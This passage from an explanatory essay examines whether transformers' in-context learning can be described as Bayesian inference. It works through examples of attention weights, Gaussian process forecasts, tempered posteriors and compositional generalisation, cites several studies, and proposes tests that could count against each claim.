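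Let the keys be (1, 0) for Ann, (0.8, 0.6) for Anna and (0, 1) for Tom, and let the query be (1, 0). With s² = 0.1, the weights are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, so the match with Ann is nearly certain and the result is close to retrieving Ann's value. With s² = 1, the weights are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, so the match is uncertain and the result is a weighted average of all three values.

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) reports a similar equivalence in networks trained to clean up a noisy vector using other vectors in the context. The trained attention layer performed the Bayes-optimal update, which was also one retrieval step in an associative memory built from the context. Both descriptions give the same formula, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network retrieves or infers in such a task.

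### Predicting from stored examples

Gaussian process regression is an intermediate case between a short summary and a table of facts. The task variable is a whole curve with no fixed dimension, but the exact Bayesian prediction is a weighted sum of the stored outputs. The kernel measures how similar the curve's heights should be at two inputs. A common choice is exp(−d²/(2w²)), where d is the distance between the inputs and w is the kernel's width.

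Suppose a weather station at kilometre 0 reads 1 degree above normal and one at kilometre 2 reads 2 degrees above normal. We want a forecast for kilometre 0.5. With a noise variance of σ², the weights on the two readings are

(G + σ²I)⁻¹k,

where k lists the similarities between the new place and the two stations, G is the table of similarities between the stations themselves, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse corrects for the fact that nearby stations partly repeat each other's information. With σ² = 0.1, we get:

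| Kernel width (km) | Weight on first reading | Weight on second | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 1.30 | 0.43 |

With the narrow kernel, the second station's reading barely affects the forecast, which lies between the first reading and the prior mean of 0 and remains very uncertain. With the wide kernel, both readings affect the forecast.

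If we remove the noise and make the kernel narrower still, the forecast at a stored input approaches the stored output, and at any other input it approaches the prior. This matches the table of facts, where Zoe is an input with no stored output. If the kernel is instead the dot product of the two inputs, the same formula gives the earlier linear regression, and running sums can replace the examples. So a forecast can be Bayesian and still depend on comparisons with stored examples, and the kernel determines how far those examples can be compressed.

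This also weakens the contrast Mittal and colleagues drew between inferring a task variable and comparing a new input with each example, because a network that makes such comparisons may be doing exact Bayesian inference about a curve.

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) showed how attention layers can compute these forecasts. Each layer finds the current estimate's error on each stored example, weights the errors by similarity to the new input, and adds a fraction of their sum to the forecast. It also shrinks the old forecast slightly to allow for noise. In the example with the wide kernel and a fraction of one half, the forecast starts at 0, rises to 1.24 and then 1.39, and settles at 1.30. A parallel calculation gives the variance, and a final step turns the forecast and variance into probabilities for a set of bins.

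They trained networks of this kind on 64 to 256 examples with 16 inputs each. The table gives the percentage of new outputs that fell inside the networks' 90% intervals:

| Kernel width | Examples in context | 8 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 256 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| 0.4 | 1,024 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 89.0 | 90.5 |
| 0.8 | 1,024 | 84.8 | 89.7 |
| 1.6 | 256 | 90.1 | 90.8 |
| 1.6 | 1,024 | 88.3 | 90.8 |

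The deeper networks stayed close to 90% even with four times as many examples as in training. The shallower ones fell short on the two wider kernels, as we would expect if each layer performs one step of a calculation that needs more steps for larger contexts.

But the design of these networks helped them considerably. Their attention already used a bell-shaped similarity function, and the researchers fixed the conversion from mean and variance to probabilities by hand. Kang and colleagues present their construction as proof that transformers can work this way, and they don't claim that ordinary training leads transformers to do so.

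### Combinations that training ruled out

Enlarging the variable doesn't answer every objection. Suppose a model trains on texts that are in capitals or written backwards, but never both. A prompt written backwards in capitals has zero probability under every training task, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, leaving the posterior undefined. If the model still continues the prompt backwards in capitals, it has combined two familiar rules, which is called compositional generalisation.

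Ujváry and colleagues found this kind of generalisation in small transformers, along with the tendency, described earlier, not to settle on one component. They compare that tendency to tempered Bayesian inference, which gives the evidence less weight by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. The earlier forecaster considers only biases of 0.8 and 0.2. If it sees 52 heads and 48 tails from a fair coin, ordinary Bayesian inference gives odds of 256 to 1 for the 0.8 bias and a forecast of 0.80. With a power of 0.1, the odds are only 1.7 to 1 and the forecast is 0.58, much closer to the true value of 0.5.

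Tempering can't explain compositional generalisation, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Ujváry and colleagues therefore conclude that no generalised Bayesian inference using only the training data can account for it. A closely related paper, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) is more favourable to the Bayesian explanation. Its transformers also combined training examples in ways that nearest-neighbour matching would not, and the posterior explained many of the results. But when the true function lay outside the prior, predictions tended to converge to wrong answers.

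The two positions differ partly over what counts as possible under the training distribution. A combination that is absent from the training sample can still have positive probability under the process that generated the sample, and the posterior is then defined and can favour the combination. The passage about Ann is an example if names and cities vary independently, since a new pairing is then rare but possible. The critique applies only where the generating process excludes the combination.

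A defender of the Bayesian account could always add the missing combinations to the prior. The behaviour would then count as Bayesian, but the training data would no longer explain it. Feder and Urbanke mention a more principled option, which treats the untrained architecture as a prior over predictors. This could explain why a network extends familiar rules in one way rather than another, but someone would have to measure that prior separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

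### What would count against each claim

A fixed-dimensional variable can't explain a model's answers if the model can correctly answer questions about an ever longer list of independent facts. It also can't explain them if swapping two people's cities in the list changes the answers accordingly but leaves any short summary the same. Both results are compatible with the broader claim that the model's forecasts match the posterior predictive for a variable of some size, because that variable could be the whole list of facts.

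A result counts against the broader claim only if it comes from a source whose prior we know, on contexts that the source can produce. Suppose a network copied just as readily after a thousand tokens of a source in which copying is useless, and neither more training nor more capacity changed this. Its predictions would then be worse than the Bayesian ones, whatever variable we chose. The gap on MetaHMM when many tasks remain plausible may be such a failure, though it shrank in larger networks. A failure of this kind would also count against the fixed-dimensional claim, which is a special case of the broader one. Compositional generalisation from impossible prompts doesn't count against either claim as applied to the training distribution, but it shows that the account can't be extended to every prompt.

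When a language model's predictions differ from Bayesian inference, we can almost always blame an unknown prior. To avoid this problem, researchers could fine-tune a model on invented passages containing conflicting statements, where the later statement corrects the earlier one in a known share of cases and the other conflicts are random errors. They could then vary that share and check whether the model's probabilities for the conflicting answers, such as Lima and Cairo, follow the posterior. If the model always chose the latest statement, whatever the share, it would be doing retrieval that Bayes' rule doesn't explain.
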